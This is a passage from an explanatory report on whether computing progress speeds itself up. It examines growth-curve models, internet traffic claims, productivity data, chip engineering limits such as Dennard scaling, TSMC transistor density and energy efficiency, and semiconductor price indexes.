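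Graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, held up better. Their cost per calculation halved every 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015 and every 3.7 years between 2015 and 2022. Coyle and Hampton chose the breaks in their trend lines in advance. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had just ended, and 2015 mainly for even spacing. Their results are therefore good evidence that progress was slower after 2015, but weak evidence that it slowed in that year.

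### Was the growth rate itself rising?

Writing before the slowdown, Kurzweil (2001) drew a much bolder conclusion from similar data, that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 well-known calculators and computers, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

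Kurzweil explained this by a general principle that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next. Each method of building computers follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a ceiling. Another method takes over as the old one levels off. He counted five such methods so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

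His mathematical model is less favourable to a self-accelerating loop than his prose. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. This loop gives ordinary exponential growth, with a growth exponent of exactly 1. To reproduce the rising growth rate in his data, he added spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at its own fixed rate:

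dW/dt = c N V

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to N, so it doubles whenever spending doubles. If spending stayed constant, so would the growth rate. The model therefore produces super-exponential growth only when spending rises, and the acceleration is not self-sustaining. Kurzweil argued that cheaper computing attracts more spending, which would make spending part of the feedback loop, but his equations do not derive the rise in spending from cheaper computing.

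The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data implies a doubling time of about 1.2 years in 2000 and 1.0 years in 2015. Even graphics processors improved much more slowly than that after 2015. His account of the early years is also doubtful, because Nordhaus's rates imply that computing power per dollar doubled only about every eleven years on average between 1910 and 1950, and that nearly all of the improvement came after 1945.

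Four researchers at the Santa Fe Institute put the idea of a rising growth rate to a proper statistical test. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six historical series. These cover the storage, transmission and processing of information, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of them start in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the data points that set a new record and fitted the curve

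y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and pace, and λ determines the shape. (This λ is unrelated to the one in Jones's equation.) Differentiating the curve gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), which is the growth equation with p = 1 − λ. Growth is exponential if λ is 0, and y reaches infinity on a finite date if λ is negative.

In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, even after the researchers allowed for the tendency of neighbouring data points to err in the same direction. A single constant growth rate does not fit these histories. The evidence for this is fairly strong, but it does not establish that growth was still accelerating when the data ended.

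Other curves fit about as well as the one that goes to infinity. They include Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials, each with a constant growth rate, that meet at a break like the one Nordhaus found around 1944. Nagy and colleagues compared the curves using a score that penalises extra parameters. The curve that goes to infinity scored worse than the pair of exponentials in five of the six series and better than the double exponential in four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best. The estimated dates at which it would reach infinity were also too uncertain to mean much.

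If growth jumped once to a higher constant rate, there is no continuing acceleration to explain. Nagy and colleagues disliked the broken exponential for forecasting because a trend that has changed once may change again. On Coyle and Hampton's evidence, the growth rate did change again, and it fell. Nagy and colleagues could not have seen this because their data came from a database published in 2006.

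Super-exponential growth can arise without a feedback loop in which better computers help design the next ones. Nagy and colleagues derive their curve from a model in which an innovation has many separate requirements and is complete only when the last of them is met. They assume that cost falls as the innovation becomes more likely to have arrived by a given date. If there is a latest possible date for completion, cost falls to zero and performance goes to infinity as that date approaches.

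*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) defends the simple exponential instead, citing many studies in which individual technologies improve at a constant yearly rate over the long run. On this view, stretches that look like S-curves are mostly noise. For example, the optical method for printing chip circuits seemed to level off, but only temporarily. The two positions may be compatible. Nagy and colleagues' series for calculation runs from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and a succession of technologies would look super-exponential as a whole if each improved at a constant rate that was faster than the one before.

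### How curves, dates and measures change the answer

Suppose three technologies start at 1 and initially grow at a rate that would double them every two years. One keeps growing exponentially, one follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000, and one has a growth exponent of 1.01. After 20 years they stand at 1,024, 1,014 and 1,317. After 40 years they stand at about 1 million, 91,000 and 3 million.

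Real measurements are seldom good enough to distinguish the three curves in the first 20 years, so a good fit to past data does little to show which one growth will follow. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers and got improvement rates of 46% and 27% a year. Compounded over two years, that discrepancy is proportionally larger than the gap between 1,024 and 1,317. The S-curve is even harder to detect, because its growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, it is still growing at 99% of its original rate.

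The choice of dates matters at least as much as the choice of curve. Nordhaus's series shows acceleration if it starts in 1900, because it barely changed for the first four decades. It shows a slowdown over 1945 to 1985, acceleration over 1975 to 1995, and another slowdown since 1995.

Different measures of computing also give different rates over the same period. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) brought together four earlier studies and found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s when measured in instructions per second, but every 7.7 years when measured in floating-point operations per second. Over 75 years that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 200,000. For the quarter-century before 2015, AI Impacts put the pace at tenfold roughly every four years by either measure, which suggests acceleration. But for the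 last six to eight years of that period, it found growth had slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

The four studies are also not fully independent. Two of them rely on data that Moravec collected, and AI Impacts suspected that the others draw on similar sources. One of the four is a Wikipedia table with only two entries before 1990. AI Impacts spent about half an hour trying to verify the table's figure for 2015 and failed.

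Tuomi made a broader complaint of this kind in 2002. He argued that Moore's law became popular partly because its wording was loose enough for people to choose whichever data supported it, and that none of the common versions had ever been accurate. One ambiguity is whether the law describes the best chips or ordinary ones. Moore's 1979 chart includes Intel chips from the two preceding years, and most of them had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the trend line allowed.

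Nagy and colleagues also tracked only the record-holding machines, a sensible choice because it did not require data on every machine. But a feedback loop depends more on the tools engineers use, which may improve earlier or later than the record.

Tuomi also denied that Moore's law had driven the industry. He attributed its growth to unusual economic conditions, in which supply led demand and customers bought whatever the industry produced. He called the industry a laboratory of endogenous growth, meaning growth that comes from within a system rather than from outside demand. This is close to describing a feedback loop, but it involves more than better design tools. For example, general-purpose microprocessors let chip makers pass much of the cost of designing complex systems on to software developers. Chip prices don't include that cost, so they can overstate how much easier it became to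 build a whole system, including its software.

### Internet users and traffic

Internet statistics are a common source of stories about acceleration, often because people confuse a large number with a high growth rate. In an example from Kurzweil, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines over two years in the 1980s, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and the public noticed.

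The share of people online is growing much more slowly than it used to. It rose by an average of 8% a year between 2005 and 2026. ITU (2026) estimates that it rose by less than 3% in the last of those years, when about 200 million people came online.

Most of this slowdown reflects saturation rather than stagnating technology. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries, according to IT-Online. Low-income countries have plenty of room for growth, but income, skills and coverage are more likely to limit it than the pace of invention. Fifth-generation mobile networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones.

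Traffic has no such ceiling, because each user can always send more data. In the late 1990s many people repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko wrote, in a message that Mauch (2010) quoted on a mailing list for network engineers, that an April 1998 US Department of Commerce paper attributed the 100-day figure to UUNET, a large network operator. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold each year.

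Odlyzko had been correcting the story for years. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, put the true rate at about 100% a year in 1998. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, later showed by simple arithmetic that the popular figure was impossible:

1. The main US network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994.
2. Doubling every three months multiplies traffic by 16 each year, and by almost 17 million in six years.
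3. By the end of 2000 the network would therefore have carried about 240 million terabytes a month.
4. Shared among 500 million users, a generous estimate, this comes to 1.5 million bits per second for each of them, day and night.

Most users at the time had modems that could transmit at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. The story had some basis, since traffic had doubled every three or four months for a short period in 1995 and 1996. Before and after that, it roughly doubled each year, with annual growth between 70% and 150%.

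The most reliable long series comes from ESnet, a research network whose figures Odlyzko presented in 2008. Its monthly traffic rose from 0.079 terabytes in June 1990 to 2,670 in June 2007, an average of 85% a year. Growth averaged 104% a year from 1990 to 1995, 57% from 1995 to 2001 and 99% from 2001 to 2007. Traffic became 34,000 times as large without any lasting rise in its growth rate. It was flat in 1995–96, the year of the famous burst in internet traffic. ESnet is only one research network, however, and may not represent the internet as a whole.

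Traffic growth then slowed across the wider internet, falling to 20 to 30% a year in industrialised countries by 2015 (Odlyzko 2017, *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*). Mobile data seemed to be an exception for a while, but its growth in the United States fell from more than 100% in 2013 to 26% in 2014. Odlyzko and Coffman had wrongly forecast that traffic would keep doubling every year for a decade or more.

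He did not regard the slowdown as stagnation. Network technology was improving faster than demand, so operators could carry the extra traffic without investing more. He thought growth had slowed mainly because video was moving online more gradually than expected and because people were shifting to mobile devices, which had small screens, limited batteries and data caps. The most valuable uses often need little data. For example, people once paid high prices for text messages.

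Earlier data from the Swiss academic network SWITCH support him. Between 1996 and 2001, its incoming traffic from the United States grew by 88% a year while the capacity of the link grew by 165%. When the operators tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in 1998, traffic growth sped up only briefly. People's habits and budgets seem to have determined how fast traffic grew at least as much as the equipment did. Internet traffic is therefore a poor test of whether technology speeds up its own improvement. Traffic growth can slow without any slowdown in network progress, and it can speed up just because people start watching more video.

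### Productivity and the stagnation debate

Labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, grew more slowly in the United States in the early 2010s, though one might expect it to grow faster if digital technology were speeding up progress in general. *Prices of High-tech Products, Mismeasurement, and Pace of Innovation* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that business-sector labour productivity grew by just over 0.5% a year from 2010 to 2015, well below the pace of the 1995–2004 boom and below the already reduced pace of 2004–2010.

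The economist Robert Gordon takes the slowdown in productivity growth as a sign that the computer revolution was less important than the industrial revolution of the late nineteenth century, and that most of its benefit to productivity growth has passed. Tyler Cowen had similarly suggested in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that rich countries had used up their easiest sources of growth. Others blame weak demand, in which case the slowdown would have little to do with the pace of invention.

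Byrne and colleagues find that errors in measuring computing prices cannot explain the productivity slowdown. They accept that official price indexes miss part of the fall in the price of computing, and so understate how much computing the economy produces. They used published estimates of these errors to recalculate the growth of multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. Innovation came out faster than in the official figures in the high-tech sector but slower everywhere else, so the total changed little.

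The offset arises because other businesses buy much of what the high-tech sector makes. If a bank received more computing power than the statistics recorded but its output was the same, it must have got less output from each unit of computing power. Byrne and colleagues point out that correcting the prices therefore makes the puzzle worse, because rapid innovation in computing then coexists with very slow growth in the economy as a whole.

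Another reply is that the benefits arrive late, since firms have to retrain staff and reorganise before new technology raises productivity. Computers are a precedent. According to Reed College's *Case of the Day*, US productivity growth slowed after about 1973 and stayed slow for some two decades while computers spread through offices and factories. The boom came only in the mid-1990s. Byrne and colleagues thought in 2017 that a second wave might follow. The argument is reasonable but hard to test, because a long enough delay could explain any number of disappointing years.

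The dates also show that productivity follows hardware only loosely. By Nordhaus's figures, computing progressed fastest from 1985 to 1995, but US productivity growth was slow for almost all of that decade. Someone who judged computing by productivity in 1990 would have concluded that computing was stagnating. Coyle and Hampton argue that computing power did not limit productivity in the 2010s either, and that the obstacle lies in skills, organisation and the other investments that firms need to make.

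Weak productivity growth is therefore little evidence of a hardware slowdown, and almost no evidence about whether computers help engineers design better chips. It is relevant to a wider loop, in which cheaper computing makes the whole economy richer and the extra income pays for more research. That loop cannot have been very strong between 2004 and 2015, when computing kept getting cheaper but growth in output per hour kept slowing.

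Productivity figures for the digital industries are a slightly closer measure of the feedback loop within computing. Coyle and Hampton cite research on the United Kingdom, where labour productivity growth in information and communication more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019, though it was still the country's fastest-growing sector. But the sector includes broadcasters and publishers as well as software firms, and it excludes chip factories.

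## Engineering measurements: transistor size, clock speed and processor performance

Engineers can measure progress in computing without using prices, by transistor size, processor clock speed, and the time and energy a program takes to run. Improvement in most of these measures slowed before 2010. In the table, logic circuits are those that calculate rather than store data, and TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms.

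| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per unit of energy | Doubled every 1.57 years | Doubled every 2.6 years | About 2000 |
| Speed of Intel desktop processors on a single task | Rose 58% a year | Rose 33–34%, then 17% a year | About 2000 and 2005 |
| Clock speed | Rose rapidly | Almost flat | 2003–04 |
| Time between Intel's technology nodes | Two years | Nearly five years | After 2014 |
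| Density of TSMC's logic circuits | Doubled about every two years | Doubles every four to eight years | After 2020 |

Of these changes, only Intel's delay happened in the 2010s. Processors improved much more slowly in that decade than in the 1990s, but most of the slowdown happened between 2000 and 2005, when transistors were still shrinking on schedule.

### Heat and the end of rising clock speeds

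Under Dennard scaling, a new technology node did more than make transistors 30% shorter. Each one could also switch about 40% more often per second and used half the power, as the economist Flamm (2020) sets out in *Measuring Moore's Law*. The saving in power follows from a formula for the power that a switching circuit uses:

P = αCV²f

C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge each switch moves, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of transistors that switch in each clock cycle. Dennard scaling reduced both capacitance and voltage by 30% per node. The table shows each quantity after one node as a multiple of its previous value, first with the voltage falling and then with the voltage constant.

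| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Voltage stuck, clock still rising | Voltage and clock both stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

As long as the supply voltage fell, designers could fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run them 40% faster without producing more heat. But transistors leak some current even when they are off. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers also have to lower the voltage at which the transistors turn on, and this increases the leakage exponentially. They therefore had to stop reducing the supply voltage at the old rate. Without that reduction, raising the clock speed by 40% at each node doubles the heat from each square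 millimetre.

Flamm dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2003–04. A fast Pentium 4 of that time ran at 3.2 GHz (3.2 billion ticks a second) and used about 75 watts. If clock speeds had risen another 40% at each of Intel's next five nodes, they would have reached about 17 GHz in 2014. Intel's fastest processors instead stayed at or below 4 GHz until shortly before Flamm wrote. IBM reached 5.5 GHz in 2012 with a mainframe processor that needed advanced cooling, but its successors ran more slowly.

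Dennard scaling itself seems to have faded over several years. Turing Award-winning computer architects Hennessy and Patterson (2019) write in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* that it slowed significantly in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012. Their later date is compatible with Flamm's because clock speeds stop rising once a chip produces as much heat as its cooling can remove, which can happen while transistors are still becoming somewhat more efficient.

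### How fast a processor finishes one task

Performance also depends on how much a processor does in each clock tick, so Flamm used the SPEC benchmarks. These are sets of real programs whose running times engineers combine into a single score. The "integer" programs include code processing, gene-sequence search and video compression. The "floating-point" programs do heavier mathematics, such as fluid dynamics and weather prediction. Flamm fitted growth rates to the scores of Intel's desktop processors.

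| Period | Integer programs | Time to double | Floating-point programs | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% a year | 1.5 years | 64% a year | 1.4 years |
| 2000–2004 | 33–34% a year | 2.4 years | 33–34% a year | 2.4 years |
| 2005–2016 | 17% a year | 4.4 years | 25% a year | 3.1 years |

Performance rises nearly a hundredfold in a decade at 58% a year, but less than fivefold at 17%. The breaks in the growth rate fall close to 2000 and 2006, when SPEC replaced its benchmark programs, and scores from different versions are not comparable. The new programs may therefore explain some of the exact timing, but they could hardly explain a drop from 58% to 17%.

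A further slowdown within the 2010s is less clear. Flamm found a decline of only a fraction of a percentage point after 2012. Hennessy and Patterson, who also use SPEC's integer programs, describe a steeper slowdown, with annual improvement falling from 52% before the end of Dennard scaling to 23%, then 12%, and finally 3% in the years before 2018. Flamm's 17% could be an average of their middle two figures. His data end in 2016 and barely cover the period to which the 3% applies, so that figure has less support than the earlier slowdown.

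Heat also limited how much a processor could do in each tick. From 1986 to about 2002, designers made processors faster by having them work on many instructions at once. Hennessy and Patterson describe a typical modern core with up to 60 instructions in progress, of which about 15 are branches, where the program may go either way. The processor guesses each branch, starts on the instructions that should follow, and throws that work away if the guess was wrong. To waste work no more than 10% of the time, it must guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, because 0.993^15 is about 0.9. Few programs are that predictable. On a set of SPEC programs, an Intel Core i7 discarded an average of 19% of the instructions it executed. Working further ahead would have wasted more energy when energy had already become the main constraint.

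The main SPEC scores measure one task at a time, so they barely reflect extra processors on the same chip. SPEC's "rate" versions run several copies of a program at once, but no rule fixes the number of copies. Neither version covers graphics processors, and the programs listed under artificial intelligence in the 2006 set include ones that play chess and Go by older methods. The main scores are most relevant to software that must run its steps in order. If chip designers relied heavily on such software, the yearly speedup in their work from better computers was much smaller in 2010 than in 2000.

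### More cores and the limits of parallel work

When clock speeds stopped rising, manufacturers used their extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Four cores can do four times as much work as one, but only if the work divides into pieces that can run at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share s of the original running time belongs to steps that must happen in order, then n cores speed up the program by a factor of

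1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a program needs 100 seconds on one core, and 10 of those seconds go to steps that cannot run in parallel, four cores cut the other 90 seconds to 22.5. The program then takes 32.5 seconds and runs about three times as fast. With 64 cores it takes 11.4 seconds and runs 8.8 times as fast. It can never run more than ten times as fast, however many cores it uses. Even if only one second in the hundred is sequential, 64 cores give a speed-up of about 39. Hennessy and Patterson point out that this still takes the power of 64 processors, so more than a third of the energy is wasted.

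Programmers also have to do extra work to divide a program among cores, whereas a faster clock sped up existing software without changes. Flamm notes that improving software costs more than buying cheaper hardware did. The move to many cores therefore shifted part of the work of making software faster from chip makers to programmers.

Heat eventually limits the number of cores as well. The last column of the earlier table shows that, with voltage and clock speed both fixed, heat per unit of area still rises by 43% at each node. A chip already at its heat limit could run only 70% of its transistors at full speed after one node and 49% after two. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part that has to stay off.

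Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) made a more careful estimate in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*. They combined the industry's own projections for future transistors with the speed and power use of 152 real processors. They then searched possible designs at each node, including chips with one large core and many small ones, for the one that ran a set of highly parallel programs fastest within fixed limits on area and power. Even the best designs had to keep 21% of the chip switched off at the 22-nanometre node and more than half at 8 nanometres. Performance would rise 7.9-fold between 2008 and 2024 (14% a year), compared with 32-fold (24% a year) if it doubled at each of the five nodes.

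This estimate relied on optimistic industry projections that clock speeds would almost quadruple by 2024. However, the study considered only general-purpose cores and designs resembling graphics processors, not circuits built for a single task. Designers can also avoid switching cores off by running all of them more slowly. Flamm reports that by 2020 desktop computers were already lowering their clock speeds or idling some cores under heavy loads. LineShine, a Chinese machine, leads TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) ranking of supercomputers. Its processors have 304 cores each and run at 1.55 GHz, half the clock speed of a Pentium 4 from more than twenty years earlier.

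### When new nodes arrived

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, the industry introduced a new technology node about every three years. The interval then shortened to two years and stayed there until 2014. This is the clearest acceleration in the engineering record, and at first it looks like the result of a feedback loop. Flamm describes chip-making as self-reinforcing.

However, he attributes the shorter interval mostly to organisation. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a shared timetable meant to speed up new nodes and help American firms compete. The common schedule mattered a great deal because a node needs new optics, materials, machines and software at the same time. Intel also had its own reason to hurry, since in 1991 it was three years behind the makers of memory chips. It caught up in 1997 by moving to a new node every two years while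 others still took three. Better computers may have made the faster schedule possible, but they had been improving for two decades without shortening the three-year cycle.

The two-year cycle ended with Intel's 14-nanometre node in 2014. Intel had planned its products around that cycle, introducing a new node one year and a new processor design the next. It acknowledged in its 2016 annual report that this pattern was over. Its 10-nanometre products were delayed until late 2019 at the earliest, a gap of nearly five years between nodes.

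### Transistor density up to 2026

Transistor density had fallen behind its traditional pace well before that delay. Figures that Intel gave its investors in 2015 imply that the average area per transistor shrank by 38% at each node from 2002 to 2012, instead of the traditional 50%, mainly because the wiring between transistors had become more complicated. At that rate density doubles every 2.9 years. Flamm finds it puzzling that the reduction was identical at five nodes in a row and suspects that Intel reported a trend line rather than measurements. By Intel's account, the step to 14 nanometres halved the area, so density improved fastest just before the company stalled.

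Hennessy and Patterson compare Intel's chips with a trend of doubling every two years and find that the chips began to fall behind around 2000. By 2018 the gap was a factor of about 15, or nearly eight years of progress at the old pace.

TSMC's record looks quite different. The next table uses the gains TSMC reports for its logic circuits and the year each node entered volume production. Node names roughly follow the old nanometre labels, so N7 is the 7-nanometre node. A14 comes after N2.

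| Step | Years | Gain in logic density | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2015–2018 | 3 times | 1.9 years |
| N7 to N5 | 2018–2020 | 1.84 times | 2.3 years |
| N5 to N3E | 2020–2023 | 1.6 times | 4.4 years |
| N3E to N2 | 2023–2025 | Up to 1.2 times | 7.6 years or more |
| N2 to A14 (planned) | 2025–2028 | More than 1.2 times | Up to 11 years |

In the late 2010s, transistor density stalled at Intel but was still close to doubling every two years at TSMC. TSMC's slowdown came in the 2020s and has been severe. TSMC describes A14 as a full node, but its 20% gain in density reduces the area of a circuit by only 17%. TSMC (2026) announced two smaller updates: a version of N2 for 2028 that is 2 to 3% denser, and a node called A13 for 2029 that takes up 6% less area than A14. A16, a variant for high-performance chips that TSMC had planned for 2026, will arrive in 2027,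 according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*.

From 2015 to 2025, TSMC's gains multiply to a factor of nearly 11, almost exactly the same as Intel's reported gains between 2002 and 2012. The comparison favours TSMC, since its figures cover only logic circuits, whereas Intel's are averages across whole chips, including memory and analogue circuits, which shrink less. For N2, Tom's Hardware reports a density gain of 15% on a mixed chip, which SemiWiki describes as 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue. At 15% every two years, density takes ten years to double. Many chips are more than 30% memory. In 2020 AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* estimated that a typical design, with 70% memory and 30% logic, would shrink by about 26% at most in the move to 3 nanometres.

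Samsung also said in 2019 that it was keeping pace with Moore's law. AnandTech expected its 3-nanometre chips to be similar to TSMC's in speed and power use but less dense. Liang reports in *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* that by January 2026 both companies were advancing 2-nanometre production, but that their lower yields (the share of chips that work) left TSMC as the only supplier to outside customers. Progress in density therefore now depends largely on TSMC.

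### Energy per calculation

For about half a century, the number of calculations a computer could perform with a given amount of energy doubled every 1.57 years. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues documented this trend in 2010 and found that it reached back to vacuum tubes, long before Dennard scaling. When Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016, they found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. This slowdown reduces the improvement over a decade from 83-fold to 14-fold.

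One exception is the chip maker AMD, which improved the energy efficiency of its laptop processors 31.7-fold between 2014 and 2020, doubling it every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed that the company had beaten its 25-fold target. However, AMD's measure reflects typical use, and laptops are idle much of the time. Designers can cut idle power sharply by switching off unused circuits, but this doesn't help a computer that runs at full load all day.

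New transistors alone now improve efficiency too slowly to sustain Koomey's slower trend, a doubling every 2.6 years. Tom's Hardware reports that N2 chips, after two years of development, use 25 to 30% less power than N3E chips at the same speed. At that pace, efficiency would double only every four to five years if nothing else improved. TSMC promises a further reduction of up to 30% from A14, but over three years, which implies a doubling time of nearly six years. To stay on the 2.6-year trend, designers have to get the rest of the improvement from better circuits, less data movement and more specialised chips.

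Energy efficiency limits the size of the largest machines. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 60.94 billion calculations per second for each watt, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Its speed of 1.809 exaflop/s (1.809 billion billion FLOP/s) therefore requires about 30 megawatts. An equally efficient machine ten times as fast would need about 300 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

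### Supercomputers

TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year since 1993, by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. The task divides well among many processors, so it avoids most of the limits imposed by Amdahl's law, but growth in performance still slowed. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. In mid-2015, The Next Platform (2015) reported that growth from one list to the next had been at an all-time low for two years. Five years later, TOP500 (2020) described a flattening curve, with the combined speed of all 500 machines rising from 2.22 to 2.43 exaflop/s in six months, or about 20% a year.

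Buying patterns may also have contributed to the slowdown. According to The Next Platform, some buyers were holding back their budgets until the first exascale machines (those exceeding one exaflop/s) had been proven. Buyers were also replacing machines less often, which slows performance growth on the list even if the machines on sale are improving steadily. Turnover has since fallen further. In November 2026 only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the lowest number ever, and the top ten had not changed since June, according to TOP500 (2026). The ranking also omits any machine whose owner does not submit a result, so it may be a poor guide to the computers that AI companies use.

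The largest machines have nevertheless become much faster. LineShine alone reaches 2.198 exaflop/s, almost as much as the entire list combined in mid-2020. Nearly all of its speed comes from parallelism, as it has 13.8 million cores that each average about 100 calculations per clock cycle.

### Stacking, specialised circuits and better software

Engineers found several ways to improve computers without shrinking transistors, including stacking components vertically. Samsung began commercial production of flash memory with vertically stacked cells in 2013, which let storage capacity keep growing without finer features. Memory suits stacking because it produces little heat. At the 45-nanometre node, a 100-square-millimetre chip would use less than 10 watts if it held only memory, compared with almost 90 watts if it held only logic.

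Manufacturers also join several chips in one package, whose size they measure in multiples of the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. TSMC makes packages of 5.5 times that area in 2026 and plans 14 times for 2028, with room for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. Package area would therefore grow about 2.5-fold in two years, while transistor density gains little more than 20% in three. But the larger packages contain more silicon to manufacture, power and cool.

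Specialised circuits get more performance from each transistor. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in use since 2015, runs trained neural networks and does little else. Hennessy and Patterson report that it was 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor on six common tasks in Google's data centres and more than 80 times as energy-efficient. It multiplies numbers in a grid of 65,536 small units, represents each number with only 8 bits, and uses far less of its energy to fetch data. On an ordinary processor, reading from even a small nearby memory can take about 200 times as much energy as an addition.

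At 17% a year, a general-purpose processor would need 21 years to become 29 times as fast. For AI, one change of design therefore outweighed a decade of slowdown. But the gain came from making the chip less general, and a designer can remove most of that generality only once. After that, specialised chips also depend on better transistors, larger packages and further cuts in numerical precision. The same applies to graphics processors.

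The hardware slowdown also gave programmers a reason to use chips more efficiently. Hennessy and Patterson describe an experiment with matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI. Rewriting a simple Python program in C, a faster language, made it 47 times as fast. Dividing the work among cores, arranging the data to suit the processor's memory and using special instructions made it more than 62,000 times as fast as the original. They concede that the example exaggerates the usual gap, since most programmers would use a library that experts had already tuned. But they think many programs could still run 100 to 1,000 times as fast on the same chip.

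## Price statistics: did computing stop getting cheaper?

Official US statistics suggest that microprocessors almost stopped getting cheaper in the early 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tracks their prices in its producer price index, which covers what American producers charge. Flamm calculates that the microprocessor index fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, 38% a year from 2005 to 2007, 11% a year from 2007 to 2011 and only 3% a year from late 2011 to early 2015. After three years, a $1,000 chip would cost $125 if its price fell by 50% a year and $913 if it fell by 3% a year.

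Economists disagree about how much of this slowdown is real. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that it is largely a measurement error and that quality-adjusted prices kept falling by about 42% a year until 2013. Flamm thinks the slowdown is real and that their figure comes from a faulty model. Each side has a good objection to the other's index, and simpler measures of computing per dollar fall in between.

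### How a price index can miss better chips

New chips are usually better than old ones, so comparing average prices from year to year mixes changes in price with changes in quality. A matched-model index avoids this by following the price of the same product over time. It works well if sellers cut the price of old models when better ones arrive.

Intel, which dominated the market, used to cut the prices of its chips after launch. Byrne and colleagues report that every desktop processor Intel launched in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. The share fell to about 60% for chips launched between 2004 and 2009, and to about 20% for those launched between 2010 and 2012. The practice then nearly disappeared. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) examined Intel price lists and found that no chip that stayed on sale changed price between spring 2015 and early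 2018.

Two chips from those lists show why this matters. In 2015 Intel launched the i5-6400, which ran at 2.7 GHz, for $182. In 2017 it launched a replacement, the i5-7400, at the same price. The new chip ran at 3.0 GHz, 11% faster, with the same number of cores, amount of on-chip memory and power rating. The table assumes that buyers value the two chips in proportion to their clock speed, so that $182 for the new one is as good a deal as $164 for the old one.

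| | 2015 | 2017, as Intel priced them | 2017, if Intel had cut the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| i5-6400 (2.7 GHz) | $182 | $182 | $164 |
| i5-7400 (3.0 GHz) | Not on sale | $182 | $182 |
| Matched-model index | | No change | −10% |
| Hedonic index, all chips | | −5% | −10% |
| Hedonic index, new chips only | | −10% | −10% |

The matched-model index compares the i5-6400 only with itself. When Intel withdraws that chip, the index drops it, and the 10% improvement never appears. A hedonic index uses statistics to estimate what extra quality is worth and adjusts for it when comparing different chips. Even a hedonic index captures only half of the improvement if it gives the overpriced old chip the same weight as the new one. Byrne and colleagues therefore prefer to use prices only from each chip's first four quarters on sale.

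Adams and Sawyer found the same problem in real data. In the last quarter of 2017, Intel's 12 new chips cost about 27% less than continuing chips with the same measured characteristics, while the prices of the continuing chips did not change. A matched-model index would therefore have shown no price change that quarter, though 12 chips are a small sample.

BLS has since changed its method. It stopped publishing the microprocessor index in April 2015, apparently to protect confidential data, and has used a hedonic model for desktop processors since its January 2018 figures, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*. Adams and Sawyer say the model excludes chips more than 15 months old.

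### An index that never slowed

Byrne and colleagues measured quality by the SPEC benchmark scores of 177 Intel desktop chips, about half of those launched between 2000 and 2013. For each pair of neighbouring years they estimated the equation

ln P = a + b ln S + dD

P is a chip's list price and S its SPEC score. D is 1 for prices from the later year and 0 for those from the earlier one. The coefficient b measures how much more a faster chip costs, and d measures how much the price of a chip with the same performance changed between the two years. The researchers also ran a version that replaced the SPEC score with technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores and power use. The table gives the yearly fall in price by each method.

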